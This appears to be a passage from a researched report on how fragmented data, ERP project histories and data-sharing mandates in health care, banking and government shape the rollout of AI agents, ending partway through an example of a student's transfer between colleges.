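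Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011) provides a better basis for judging the odds, with an analysis of 1,471 IT projects. The projects cost about $170 million each on average, according to CIO Insight's *‘Black Swan’ IT Projects Can Sink Enterprises* (2011). The average overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran by an average of 200%. Governments and businesses did about equally badly, according to Information Age's *Private sector IT projects just as bad as in public sector*. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's main example is the clothing company Levi Strauss, which planned a $5 million project and ended up taking a $192.5 million charge against its earnings.

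If both figures are simple averages, the worst sixth of projects contributes 33 percentage points (200 ÷ 6) to the overall average overrun of 27%. The other five-sixths must then have finished about 8% under budget on average. Most projects in the sample did not go far over budget, but a minority did. Birmingham, at nearly 600% over, is extreme even for that minority.

Delays followed a different pattern from cost overruns. CIO Insight reports that projects took 55% longer than planned on average, while the worst sixth by cost took almost 70% longer. If the two figures are comparable, the remaining projects ran about 52% late. Lateness was therefore normal, even for projects that kept to their budgets. For anyone estimating when a technology will arrive, these delays matter more than the cost figures.

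The sample covers many kinds of IT overhaul, not just attempts to combine records. A project can also meet its budget and still be useless. *When Too Much IT Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, cites studies in which 30% to 75% of new systems fell short in some way, such as by producing no measurable financial gain.

### Did the companies that finished do better?

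Hitt and colleagues matched SAP's records of American licence sales from 1986 to 1998 with the accounts of publicly traded companies. Their data had 24,037 observations, each covering one firm in one year, and 4,069 of these came from about 350 firms that adopted SAP's software. After allowing for industry, year, capital and labour, adopters were 2.3% to 4.2% more productive than other firms, depending on the measure of output. Investors also valued adopters about 13% more highly relative to their assets. That premium fell to under 3% in a smaller sample of large firms where the researchers could also account for spending on computers, so much of the 13% may have had little to do with the software.

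Good firms may simply be more likely to buy ERP. Hitt and colleagues therefore also compared adopters with themselves at different stages.

| Measure | During rollout, compared with before | Further change on completion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity, from value added | +3.6% | −4.7% | −1.1% |
| Productivity, from total output | +2.4% | −1.7% | +0.7% |
| Stock-market value | +6.3% | +1.6% | +7.9% |

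Sales per employee, return on assets and the speed at which firms sold their stock all rose significantly during the rollout, although the researchers had expected performance to fall. They suggest the most likely explanation is that firms were already using parts of the system before declaring it finished. The productivity estimates in the table are weaker evidence because chance could account for any of them. Of the table's figures, only the 7.9% total for market value passes the usual statistical test.

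More integration wasn't always better. Firms that installed the manufacturing, finance and human-resources modules had a market value about 9% higher than that of non-adopters. Firms that also installed project management had a premium of only about 5%.

The data stop soon after most firms finished their rollouts, so the study can't show long-run effects. Spare cash might explain both a firm's good performance and its decision to buy ERP. Companies that went bankrupt may have dropped out of the accounts, which would raise the average. Wu was the SAP Alliance Liaison at Drexel University, and SAP supplied the data. Even so, the average adopter seems to have come through the rollout without lasting harm, and investors thought it had gained something. These results are hard to reconcile with the impression that Hershey and Birmingham give.

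The accounts may not show what the organisation gained. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a "productivity J-curve", in which a new technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it. Suppose a firm normally produces £100 million of output a year. It takes 5% of its staff off their usual work to redesign how it handles orders, and output falls to £95 million. The wage bill hasn't changed, so productivity appears to have dropped by 5%. But those staff have also produced a better way of working. If the accounts included it at its cost of £5 million, output would still be £100 million and measured productivity would not fall.

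Measured productivity is too low while the firm invests in reorganisation, but later it is too high. The staff return to their usual work, and the new procedures lift output to £103 million. Productivity appears to have risen by 3% with no increase in inputs, because the accounts don't count the procedures as an asset that the firm paid for and is now using.

The ERP evidence only partly fits this idea. Market value rose although productivity ended roughly where it had started, as one would expect if investors were pricing in training and new procedures that the balance sheet omits. Hitt and colleagues offer that interpretation themselves. But the dip came at the end of the rollout, whereas a J-curve should dip during it. They also had too few observations from later years to detect any later rise.

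### How far does the comparison with AI agents hold?

An ERP suite could not run until the organisation had made its data uniform, but an agent can start with the systems already in place. An agent chasing late deliveries at Monsanto would have needed to recognise the same supplier under several of the 24 coding schemes, perhaps with a lookup table or a model that does the matching. Monsanto would not have had to replace the 24 schemes with one, or settle what "customer" means in every division, before the agent sent its first reminder.

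An agent is also easier to withdraw, because staff can run it on one task alongside the old procedure and, if it fails, do the work themselves the next day. Hershey could not do this once its orders depended on the new system. The risk of ruinous overruns should therefore be smaller for agents, at least until an organisation lets them change important records or dismisses the people who could take over.

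Because of these large differences, the 21 months of an average ERP installation is not a sound estimate of how long fragmented data would delay an agent. The cost figures don't help adjust that number, because Hitt and colleagues do not separate data work from the consultants' other work.

Other difficulties would be much the same with AI agents. An agent at Hershey that looked up stock in the same database would have missed the same chocolate. An agent might have helped Birmingham correct its transactions, but somebody would still have had to judge whether the system was fit to launch.

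Elf Atochem shows why reorganisation may matter as much as data. Before its ERP project, an order took four days and passed between departments seven times, yet involved only four hours of work. Over eight-hour days, an agent that halved the working time would save two hours out of 32, or about 6%, if the order still waited at every handover. The company got its improvement by merging its credit departments, merging its customer-service departments and creating the job of demand manager, who used the combined data to plan production. An organisation with agents may need similar changes, and staff who know when to overrule the software. Making these changes would lower measured productivity at first, as in the J-curve, even if the agents were useful from the start.

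ERP projects were slow and expensive, but big companies adopted the systems quickly. SAP's annual sales rose from less than $500 million in 1992 to about $3.3 billion in 1997, growth of at least 45% a year, and Hitt and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 60% of multinational firms had installed an ERP system. Companies put up with long and painful projects because they expected them to pay off. Air Products and Chemicals did not expect this, and declined to follow its competitors. It judged its old systems adequate and feared that the cost of ERP would force it to raise prices.

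Adding an agent to existing systems avoids that expense but leaves the records fragmented. The organisation still pays to store the same facts several times and to maintain old software. A change to any one of those systems can now also break the agent that relies on it.

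## How fast have laws requiring data sharing worked?

A government can order organisations to share records from their existing systems instead of moving all the records into one system. The United States has tried this with health records, and federal surveys have tracked steady but slow progress for more than a decade. Britain's banks and Estonia got working connections sooner, partly because their problem was easier.

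### American health records, from subsidy to exchange

Congress began by offering hospitals and doctors money to adopt an electronic health record (EHR), the software used to keep patient records. The HITECH Act of February 2009 created these subsidies and provided for later cuts to the Medicare payments of those that did not adopt one. The subsidies started in 2011 and eventually exceeded $30 billion. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9% of hospitals had adopted an EHR in 2008, 76% in 2014 and 99% in 2024.

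In the early years, a hospital could collect the money while exchanging very little. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office in charge of health records software, asks hospitals whether they electronically send, receive and find patient information, and whether they integrate the information they receive into their own records. Only 23% did all four in 2014, according to *US Hospitals Make Strides in Interoperability, But Challenges Remain for Physicians* (Jasmine Pennic, 2024).

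Congress therefore turned to data exchange in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The act banned information blocking, which it defined as practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. It also required suppliers of certified EHR software to offer APIs, and required ONC to support a framework for connecting the country's health networks.

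| Step | Legal basis | Took effect | Measure of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for EHRs | HITECH Act, February 2009 | 2011 | Hospitals with an EHR: 16% in 2010, 76% in 2014 |
| Ban on information blocking | Cures Act, December 2016; ONC rule, May 2020 | April 2021; fines possible from September 2023 | Exchange organisations reporting possible blocking: over 90% in 2019, 71% in 2025 |
| Standard APIs | Cures Act, December 2016; ONC rule, May 2020 | End of 2022 | 99% of hospitals had certified software in 2024 |
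| National exchange framework (TEFCA) | Cures Act, December 2016 | December 2023 | Hospitals taking part: 20% in 2024, 43% in 2025 |

The required APIs use Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), the main modern standard for exchanging health records. FHIR divides a record into standard pieces, such as a patient, a prescription or a test result, each with defined fields. A program with permission can request a patient's prescriptions from a hospital's server and receive them in the same format any other hospital would use. Since nearly all hospitals run certified software, nearly all should now have such an API, although that doesn't show how many programs use it. The required version only lets programs read records, so an agent that needs to correct a prescription has to do it some other way.

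The survey of hospitals gives the best long series on actual exchange.

| | 2014 | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that send, receive, find and integrate | 23% | 46% | 62% | 70% | 76% |

The figures for 2018 and 2023 come from ONC's *Interoperable Exchange of Patient Health Information Among U.S. Hospitals* (2024), and the latest figure comes from Patel and colleagues. The 2021 figure is the sum of the 29% of hospitals that did all four routinely and the 33% that did so sometimes, as reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital interoperability by the numbers*.

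The share of hospitals that did not do all four was 54% in 2018, then 38%, 30% and 24%. It fell by about 11% a year throughout, with no visible change in pace after the ban on information blocking took effect in 2021 or after fines became possible in 2023. The law may still have helped, because the remaining hospitals are probably the hardest to connect, so progress might have slowed without it. If the same pace continued, about 90% of hospitals would do all four by around 2033.

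These figures somewhat overstate hospitals' progress. The 70% for 2023 includes hospitals that did not exchange routinely, and only 43% of hospitals did. Just 50–60% of hospitals answer the survey, and those with poor connections may be less likely to reply. Hospitals have also kept using the older channels. Patel and colleagues report that the share of hospitals sending records through national networks rose from 35% in 2018 to 75% in 2025, while the share using mail or fax went from 71% to 73%, so an agent that handles incoming records would still have to read faxes.

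A connection between two hospitals also may not save a doctor much work. Patel and colleagues cite a survey in which only 13% of family physicians said that outside information about medication often arrived automatically, was easy to find and was easy to reconcile with their own records. However, when ONC asked hospitals about seven obstacles, including matching patients and badly formatted data, fewer hospitals considered each one a major barrier in 2025 than in 2023. In 2025, 39% still considered the most common one a major barrier.

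### TEFCA's late growth

The Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA) is a set of rules and a contract that link health networks. A hospital that joins one approved network can request records from hospitals in the others. Participation is voluntary. GovCIO Media & Research's *TEFCA Hits Half Billion Record Exchange Milestone* (2026) dates the launch to 2023, seven years after the Cures Act.

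For another year, very little happened. Then, on June 26, 2026, the federal health department, HHS (2026), announced that the total had passed a billion records, up from 10 million "in less than one year". But HHS's February press release, *TEFCA, America's National Interoperability Network, Reaches Nearly 500 Million Health Records Exchanged* (2026), dates the 10 million to January 2025, so the hundredfold increase took about 17 months.

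Someone judging the framework in January 2025, eight years after Congress asked for it, could reasonably have called it a failure. Networks tend to grow slowly at first, because joining is worth little until other hospitals have joined. The total number of records shared doesn't show how many patients benefited, though, and some of the records may have moved from older national networks, which many hospitals already used.

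### Who has paid for blocking information?

By early 2026, apparently nobody had been penalized for violating the Cures Act's data-sharing rules. Software developers and exchange networks risk fines of up to $1 million per violation, and hospitals and doctors risk lower Medicare payments. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), the fines became possible in September 2023, almost seven years after the Act passed, and the Medicare penalties in mid-2024. In September 2025 HHS announced that enforcement was now a priority.

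Mondaq's *The Wait Is Over* reports nearly 1,600 complaints submitted by February 2026. That month Thomas Keane, the head of ONC, said no enforcement action had yet taken place, according to Spencer Fane's *Information Blocking Enforcement on the Horizon*. He added that HHS had begun sending notices of potential violations, but so far only to software developers.

Information blocking nevertheless seems to have become less common. *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the share of exchange organisations experiencing it fell from 90% to 71%, as shown in the first table. The fall came before anyone was fined. The threat of fines may have caused it, or better software may have removed some of the excuses for blocking. Still, 71% is a high share for a practice that Congress banned nine years earlier, and ONC warned that some of the companies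 responsible may do it frequently.

### Does the ban protect AI agents?

According to ONC guidance, interfering with software that fetches records automatically, including "agentic artificial intelligence", could count as information blocking, because the legal definition does not depend on how someone gets the information. ONC's *Information Blocking Bootcamp 201* (2026) dates this guidance to December 2025.

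The same month, HHS proposed to put this into the regulations. The proposal, known as HTI-5, would have changed the definitions of "access" and "use" to explicitly mention automated means, "including, without limitation, autonomous AI systems", as quoted in Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

They would also have narrowed the exceptions that let an organisation refuse a request, which may matter more. ONC's fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, lists several.

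- One exception lets the holder of a record turn down a third party that wants to modify it. ONC proposed to remove this, because EHR developers could use it to keep out competitors. The exception does not cover a hospital that asks its own software supplier to allow changes, so a company selling agents has a weaker claim than the hospital that buys one.
- Another protects holders that offer access on terms they have agreed with the requester. ONC wanted to make clear that it does not cover contracts that are not at market rate or that include unconscionable terms. A high enough price can keep an agent out as effectively as a refusal.

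HHS released the final HTI-5 rule on October 26, 2026 and postponed all of these changes. ONC also scaled back the rest of the plan (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification*). It had proposed removing 34 of the 60 criteria that software must meet for certification. The final rule removed 14 and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Most of the rule takes effect in late December 2026.

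Because of the deferral, ONC's guidance and the old exceptions still apply to agents. This matters little for an agent that only reads records, since ONC already considers it covered, but more for an outside company whose agent needs to change them, because the exception for modifications remains. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it intends to develop FHIR requirements that go beyond reading. It also mentions the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to data sources and tools. These plans have no deadline for any hospital or supplier.

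In November 2026, HHS completed a new privacy rule under HIPAA, the main American law on the confidentiality of health information. Fred Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that it cuts the time for answering a patient's request for records from 30 days to 15, with one possible extension of 30 days. It also provides for free transfers to health apps that patients choose. The rule takes effect 60 days after its scheduled publication on November 19, and organisations then have 180 days to comply, until July 2027. HHS published the proposal in January 2021.

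A patient's own agent could use this right to assemble a medical history. Fifteen days is too long for an agent that has to check this morning's blood test, so that agent would still depend on the hospital's API.

### Estonia's exchange layer

Estonia launched X-Road in 2001 as a shared method for government databases to query each other over the internet while leaving the records where they are. Suppose an Estonian housing office wants to check whether a tenant has died. Its software sends a request to the office's security server, which signs and encrypts it and passes it directly to the population register's security server. That server checks that the housing office has permission for this query, fetches the answer and returns it. Both servers keep a log, and no central computer holds or reads the data.

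The register can find the right person because every resident has a personal identification code that public bodies and many private companies use. If Britain had a shared code, the agent handling Samantha Jackson's death could skip most of the work of matching her records.

Since 2008, an amendment to Estonia's Public Information Act has prohibited public bodies from setting up separate databases to collect the same data. This supports the country's "once-only" principle, under which an office that needs a fact the state already has should get it from the responsible register instead of asking the citizen again.

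X-Road's traffic grew to hundreds of millions of queries a year in about a decade in Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people. Machines make many of those queries automatically, so officials and citizens benefit less often than the total suggests. Estonia also had unusual advantages. It rebuilt its government after independence in 1991, with few old computer systems to connect, and introduced the personal code before most of the databases existed.

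X-Road doesn't settle what the data means, so the British benefit system's trouble with early paydays could happen in Estonia too.

### Open banking

British banks had a clearer reason to resist sharing data, because their competitors could receive it. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, concluded that large, established banks did not have to work hard enough for customers. Its remedy was to let customers share their account data with other companies. In February 2017 it ordered the nine largest providers of current accounts to fund a body that would write a single API standard, and to use that standard by January 13, 2018. Five of the nine needed extra time.

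To connect a budgeting app, a customer chooses a bank in the app, logs in on the bank's own site and approves the request. The bank then gives the app a digital token, which the app uses to fetch transactions. The login identifies the account, so nobody has to work out which records belong to the customer. The customer can also approve a payment that another company starts, so the API allows some limited actions as well as access to data.

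Open Banking Limited, which now runs the standard, counted about a million users in January 2020 and about 15 million in mid-2025. The banks built the connections in roughly a year, but the public took much longer to start using them. Companies had to create apps that people wanted, and customers had to trust them.

The European Union gave customers a similar right through its second Payment Services Directive, which member states had to apply from January 2018. Detailed technical standards followed in September 2019. The EU let banks design their own interfaces rather than prescribing one API, and several industry groups wrote competing specifications. When the European Commission reviewed the directive in 2023, it found that the quality of the interfaces varied and proposed stricter requirements.

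Some financial app companies had not waited for either law. They asked customers for their banking passwords, logged in as the customer and copied data off the screen, a practice known as screen scraping. It was fragile and insecure, but it worked well enough to build businesses on. AI agents with computer use can now get data the same way.

### The EU's newer laws

Three more recent EU laws are too new to judge by results, but their timetables show how far ahead legislators now plan.

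| Law | Entered into force | Main duties apply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Act | January 11, 2024 | September 12, 2025; product design from September 12, 2026 | Companies must give users of connected products, such as cars and machines, access to the data those products generate |
| Interoperable Europe Act | April 11, 2024 | July 12, 2024; assessments from January 12, 2025 | Public bodies must assess how new requirements for cross-border digital services affect interoperability |
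| European Health Data Space | March 26, 2025 | General application March 26, 2027; first patient data March 26, 2029; second group March 26, 2031 | Health providers and suppliers of EHR software must support access and exchange in a common European format |

The European Health Data Space is the most ambitious of these laws. EU countries must be able to exchange patient summaries and prescriptions from 2029, and medical images, test results and hospital discharge reports from 2031. The Commission proposed the law in May 2022, so exchange of the second group will start almost nine years later, even if every country is on time.

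The Interoperable Europe Act requires public bodies to carry out an assessment and publish the result, but it does not require them to connect their databases, and it sets no fines. A ministry could comply fully and leave its records as fragmented as before. The Data Act has penalties, which each member state sets, but it mostly covers data from machines. It would help an AI agent that schedules lorry repairs far more than one that works with pension files.

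### Why some mandates changed practice

| Case | How records are matched | Specified API | Pressure on the data holder | Does the holder gain by sharing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's X-Road | Personal code | One common method | Duplicate databases are illegal | Yes, it collects less data itself |
| British open banking | Customer logs in | One standard | Regulator's order to nine named banks | Mostly no |
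| EU open banking | Customer logs in | Several | National regulators | Mostly no |
| American health exchange | Names, birth dates and addresses | FHIR, for reading | Fines possible since 2023 | Often no |

British and EU open banking make the most useful comparison, because the law gave customers similar rights and the banks had similar reasons to delay. Britain, however, also had one specification, a body to maintain it and a short list of banks to supervise. That suggests a regulator can get unwilling companies to build good connections if it specifies exactly what they must build. The comparison is imperfect, because nine banks held most British current accounts, while the EU had thousands of banks under more than two dozen national regulators.

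American hospitals have no national patient number. Since the late 1990s, Congress has barred HHS from spending money to adopt one, largely over privacy concerns. Hospitals therefore match patients' records using details that change or contain typing errors, and a better API does not solve that problem.

Hospitals and software suppliers also have reasons not to share data. A hospital that sends a record pays for the work, but the benefit goes to the patient and the next provider, which may be a competitor. In an earlier ONC brief that HealthLeaders describes, 48% of hospitals said they shared data with providers that did not share back. Software suppliers risk losing customers, because those whose records move easily can switch to another product. The EHR Association (2026), which represents these suppliers, welcomed the decision to defer the information-blocking changes.

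Its objections may not have been self-interested, because open access creates real risks for the organisations that hold the records. Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability* lists a lawsuit by Epic, a large EHR supplier, against a health information network over alleged misuse of medical records. It also lists GuardDog Telehealth's admission, in an Epic court case, of improper record sharing. A supplier that refuses a new kind of software may be protecting its market, patients or both, and regulators can't easily tell which.

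Paying the holder avoids much of this conflict. Under HITECH, hospitals' use of EHRs rose by 60 percentage points from 2010 to 2014. The share exchanging records in all four ways took eleven years to rise by 53 points. The subsidy doesn't explain the whole difference, because buying software is simpler than cooperating with competitors, but it did give hospitals a financial reason to pursue the law's goal.

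Much of the delay in the American case came before anyone had to build anything. ONC published its main rule about three and a half years after the Cures Act, and suppliers then had until the end of 2022, another two years and eight months, to provide the API. In Britain, just over three years passed between the start of the regulator's investigation and the banks' deadline. For an agent that depends on a mandated connection, the date of a binding technical specification is therefore a better starting point for a forecast than the date of the law. The United States does not yet have such a specification for a general right for outside agents to change hospital records.

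## What holds AI agents back in government and education?

Public bodies complain about fragmented data at least as much as companies do, but the AI agents that governments have launched so far mostly do not work with difficult records. They are often limited by rules about what an agent may decide or by a shortage of people to check its work. Similarly, in education, one college can send another a transcript within minutes, but the student may wait weeks to find out which credits count.

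### What British audits found

For its January 2025 review, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology surveyed more than 500 leaders at 120 public organisations. Of those who answered, 70% said that their data was not well coordinated or interoperable and did not provide a "unified source of truth". Only 27% thought that their data systems gave them a comprehensive view of operations.

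The 70% figure combines several complaints. A hospital trust whose systems exchange data every night but disagree about patients' addresses could give the same answer as a ministry whose systems don't connect at all. The figure also describes the state of the data rather than its effect on AI projects. Unlike the sponsors of most company surveys, the department had no software to sell, but the findings did support its plans for a stronger central digital service.

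People can apply for Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners, through an online form, but caseworkers then type the details into several separate legacy systems. An agent could perhaps do that typing by operating the systems on screen, as a caseworker does. Councils report that suppliers of older software make it hard to connect to other systems or charge heavily for APIs, so a council may need a new contract before an agent can read the council's own files.

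The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) concludes that old technology and poor data are putting AI adoption at risk. It reports that 28% of central government systems counted as legacy in 2024, and that 21 of the 72 highest-risk ones still had no funding for repairs. The 28% is a rough estimate. About 15% of the organisations in the department's survey could not estimate how much legacy technology they had, and according to Computer Weekly, MPs complained that the department does not know how many legacy systems exist across government.

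Repairs are slow partly because the money for them is spent on other things. Half of the survey's respondents said this happened frequently. The driver licensing agency, for instance, had to divert funds to cope with a change in electric vehicle policy. The department had promised to work out the cost of legacy systems by January 2026, but Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary of the department's progress report to the committee, gives the new date as autumn 2026.

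However, agencies don't always have to replace old or separate systems before sharing their data. The Home Office and the driver licensing agency built an API that lets police officers fetch driving licence photographs on a handheld device. Forty-one police forces use it, and roadside checks are up to 66% faster. The API didn't require merging police and driving records first. An agent that needs one fact from one register could use the same kind of narrow connection.

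The committee also cites a National Audit Office survey of 87 government bodies, published in March 2024. Among the obstacles to AI, 70% of bodies named difficulty in hiring and keeping people with AI skills, and 62% named access to good data. The difference is about seven bodies (61 against 54), which is too small to show which problem is worse. The survey also came before most AI agents, when pilots mainly used AI to classify images, summarise text or look for patterns. The committee argues that AI needs good data "to learn", but that matters less for agents that are already trained.

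### Dead people in American benefit records

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has examined a problem much like the Jackson family's. Its chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, described the work in *Fraud and Improper Payments*, his testimony to a House subcommittee. GAO compared recipients of a health insurance tax credit with the Social Security Administration's death records and, in preliminary results, found more than 58,000 dead recipients, about 0.4% of the 2023 total. In 7,000 cases, the recorded date of death came before the person enrolled.

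GAO didn't need AI for this because both lists existed and it had access to them. Other agencies often lacked permission to use such data. The Treasury runs Do Not Pay, a service that checks payments against lists of people who should not receive them, but it gained access to the full death records only in December 2023, under a three-year law. The Treasury put the first year's net benefit at $109 million. GAO had asked Congress in 2022 to make the arrangement permanent, but when Thomas testified, it was still due to expire in December 2026.

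Thomas also warned that poor data makes AI tools flag legitimate payments, which is a serious problem when so few recipients are dead. If a million people receive a benefit and 0.4% of them, or 4,000, are dead, a program that catches every dead recipient but wrongly flags 1% of the living would flag 13,960 people, of whom 9,960, or 71%, would be alive. An investigator could work through that list, but an agent that stopped payments to everyone on it would cut off more than twice as many living people as dead ones.

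### Britain's alternative to one central database

*Connecting data to enable modern digital government* (2026), a post on the British government's official Data in government blog, sets out a plan for "reference spines", shared lists that let different systems confirm that their records refer to the same person, organisation or place. Each public body keeps its own records and adds the shared reference to them. The government is not proposing to put all its data about citizens in one place, after the NHS failed to give every patient a single detailed record.

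A council might list a home as "Flat 2, 14 High Street" while a pension fund lists the same home as "14B High St". If both also store its Unique Property Reference Number, an agent can match the two entries without interpreting the addresses, but public bodies don't use the number consistently. There is no widely adopted equivalent identifier for organisations, and the government says that people's records present similar difficulties.

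The UK government has started by defining the fields used to record data about people. The Data Standards Authority's *Person Data Standard Alpha Release* (2026) came out on June 30, 2026 as a draft for public bodies to test. It gives each field a permanent code, a plain definition, rules for recording it and a list of alternative names, so that a "forename" field in one system can be matched to a "given name" field in another. Under the standard, organisations should keep a name as the person first gave it, store any tidied version for matching separately, and keep old names with their dates.

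The draft also separates legal names from preferred ones. "Samantha" would go in one field and "Sam" in another, so an agent could see that Sam Jackson and Samantha Jackson might be the same woman, but it would still have to confirm that they are. The Data Standards Authority says the specification is "not an identity solution", so it helps with format and meaning but doesn't provide a shared identifier for linking records, as Estonia's personal code does.

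No one has to adopt it, either. Government has published data standards before, and a commenter on the blog post linked to a catalogue of them archived in 2006. Rachael Richards replied, agreeing that standards were not enough and mentioning adoption, data quality and organisations' incentives among the remaining problems. Ministries have the same weak incentive as American hospitals, because much of the benefit goes to other bodies.

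The work is also running months late. The Data Standards Authority's *DSA Steering Board minutes* from December 2025 show that officials expected the first documents on personal data by the end of March, but they appeared three months after that. Global Government Forum's *UK government roadmap outlines next steps for digital transformation* gives April 2026 as the original date for a wider data strategy, which the government later moved to the autumn. The UK government's *Data asset management policy in government* (2026) may help agents sooner. It requires departments to record what data they hold and report it centrally, which could eventually provide the government-wide inventory that earlier projects failed to produce.

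### What government agents can do so far

British departments' early plans for AI involved finding and writing text more often than automation or data matching. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology lists 142 uses at four large departments. Of these, 52 were digital assistants, drafting tools or search, seven were automation and two were data matching.

Three systems launched since then show how far governments have moved beyond that. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes the British one. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, uses the agents described in Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) and *IRS deploys Salesforce AI agents amid major workforce reduction*. Most of the information on Ukraine's Diia.AI comes from the ministry that runs it.

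| System | What it reads | What it can do to records | What slowed or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat, Britain, March 2026 | 80,000 pages of public guidance | Nothing | Long testing for accuracy and safety |
| IRS agents, United States, November 2025 | Material in three IRS divisions | Supports staff; no final decisions or payments | Several years of software modernisation |
| Diia.AI, Ukraine, September 2025 | Public guidance and state registers | Issues certificates; sends links for paying fines | Connecting registers, heavy demand, security |

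More than 7,800 people asked GOV.UK Chat over 15,000 questions in the seven weeks after its quiet release. The chatbot only provides information. It tells people not to enter personal details and filters out any they do enter. It could explain to Samantha Jackson's daughter how to report the death, but it couldn't find out whether the pension fund had been told.

Fragmented records had little to do with how long GOV.UK Chat took to launch. The team first ran large trials, including one with 10,136 users, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). Users were happier with faster answers, but the team would have to redesign some safety checks to show an answer while the system is still writing it. The chatbot did benefit from GOV.UK having already replaced more than 1,800 separate government websites.

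The IRS uses AI agents in its Office of Chief Counsel, Taxpayer Advocate Service and Office of Appeals. Paul Tatum of Salesforce, which supplies the agents, told Axios that they may not make final decisions or pay out money. That leaves open whether they can make smaller changes, such as adding a note to a case file. Salesforce had already spent several years helping these divisions modernise their basic software, so the project took longer than the purchase date of the agents suggests. Other agencies might have to do the same work first, though newer agents might not need it.

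Diia.AI goes furthest. Someone who types "I need an income certificate" gets the document in a personal account, and the assistant checks data in state registers, according to Digital State's *Ukraine Sets a Global First with AI-Driven Public Services*. In May 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation added residence certificates for adults and children, and traffic fine notices with a payment link, according to its *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). The ministry was still calling the system a test version.

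Giving advice has been much easier to expand than completing transactions. *A global case study from Google*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, describes a stage when Ukraine's government AI assistant could explain more than 150 services but complete only one. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* reports over 200,000 users and just over 6,000 certificates by March 2026, or about three per 100 users. Many users probably only wanted information, or a document that the assistant couldn't yet issue, so the ratio isn't a failure rate.

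Dmytro Ovcharenko, a technical director at Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, said in the ministry's *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025) that connecting the registers was one of the main difficulties, along with scaling, traffic and, above all, security. The ministry had expected 150,000 requests a month but was heading for 300,000. Ukraine did have an advantage over Britain, because Ukrainian registers already exchange data through Trembita, a system based on Estonia's X-Road.

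Ovcharenko also said that 70% of requests in Diia concern 20 services. On average, each of these services gets about 15 times as many requests as each of the other 130 or so (3.5% of the total against 0.23%). A government can therefore cover most of the demand by connecting a few registers. It then has much less reason to connect the others, so people with unusual requests may wait a long time for an agent that can handle them.

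Issuing a certificate is also a fairly safe transaction, because the agent only reads the register, and an error in the certificate leaves the register intact. Stopping Samantha Jackson's pension would change the system of record, and a mistake would immediately cost somebody money. None of the three systems appears to do anything like that without a person involved. Anthropic is helping Britain build an assistant that is meant to go beyond answering questions and guide people through government processes. It will begin with employment, where an agent can suggest jobs and training without altering a benefit record.

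Officials from several countries in an OECD working group wrote in September 2026 that agents' capabilities were developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. The usual safeguard is to have a person approve what the agent does, which Thomas called "vital". But an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said staff cuts had made this untenable (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The IRS introduced its agents in a year when its workforce fell from about 100,000 to 75,000.

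The staff time needed to approve an agent's changes depends partly on the quality of the data. If an agent proposes 10,000 changes a week and each takes three minutes to check, the work takes 500 hours, or about 13 full-time staff. If the records were good enough for staff to check only the 2,000 doubtful cases, fewer than three people could do it. An agency with poor records and few staff has to limit its use of the agent or reduce checking.

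### How schools and colleges keep records

Most schools and universities split a student's record between two systems. The student information system holds the official record of enrolment, attendance and final grades, and at a university often fees and credits too. The learning management system, such as Canvas or Moodle, holds course materials, assignments and the marks teachers give during the term. If a student drops a course on Monday but the learning management system only updates overnight, an agent that checks it that afternoon may remind her about homework she no longer has to do.

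Ed-Fi, OneRoster and Learning Tools Interoperability (LTI) are technical standards that connect these systems to each other and to outside software. The non-profit Ed-Fi Alliance maintains Ed-Fi, and 1EdTech, also a non-profit, maintains the other two.

| Standard | What it does | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Ed-Fi | Moves enrolment, attendance, grades and other records between American school districts' systems, and from districts to states | Local codes, which districts can define differently |
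| OneRoster | Sends class lists to learning software and can return grades | Whether a course counts towards a qualification elsewhere |
| LTI | Opens an outside tool inside the learning system with the student already signed in, and can send back a mark | What goes into the official record |

These standards let software write data as well as read it. An Ed-Fi API can accept new and corrected records, and a quiz tool connected through LTI can enter a grade. A school agent may therefore have a technical way to change records that the required version of FHIR doesn't give an agent in an American hospital. The school still has to enable this access and decide who is responsible for a wrong grade.

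Governments can also get school data from the companies that already hold it. England's Department for Education collects attendance figures from the suppliers of schools' software, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology credits this with overcoming the difficulty of sharing data between schools.

### One student's transfer

Suppose Maya has passed 20 three-credit courses at an American community college and wants to finish an engineering degree at a university.

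She first asks the college to release her transcript. Federal privacy law lets a college send records to an institution where the student is enrolling, but some colleges have withheld transcripts from students who owe them money. The transcript may arrive as structured data, a PDF or paper. American colleges don't share a common student number, so the university matches the transcript to her application by name, date of birth and whatever else the two records have in common.

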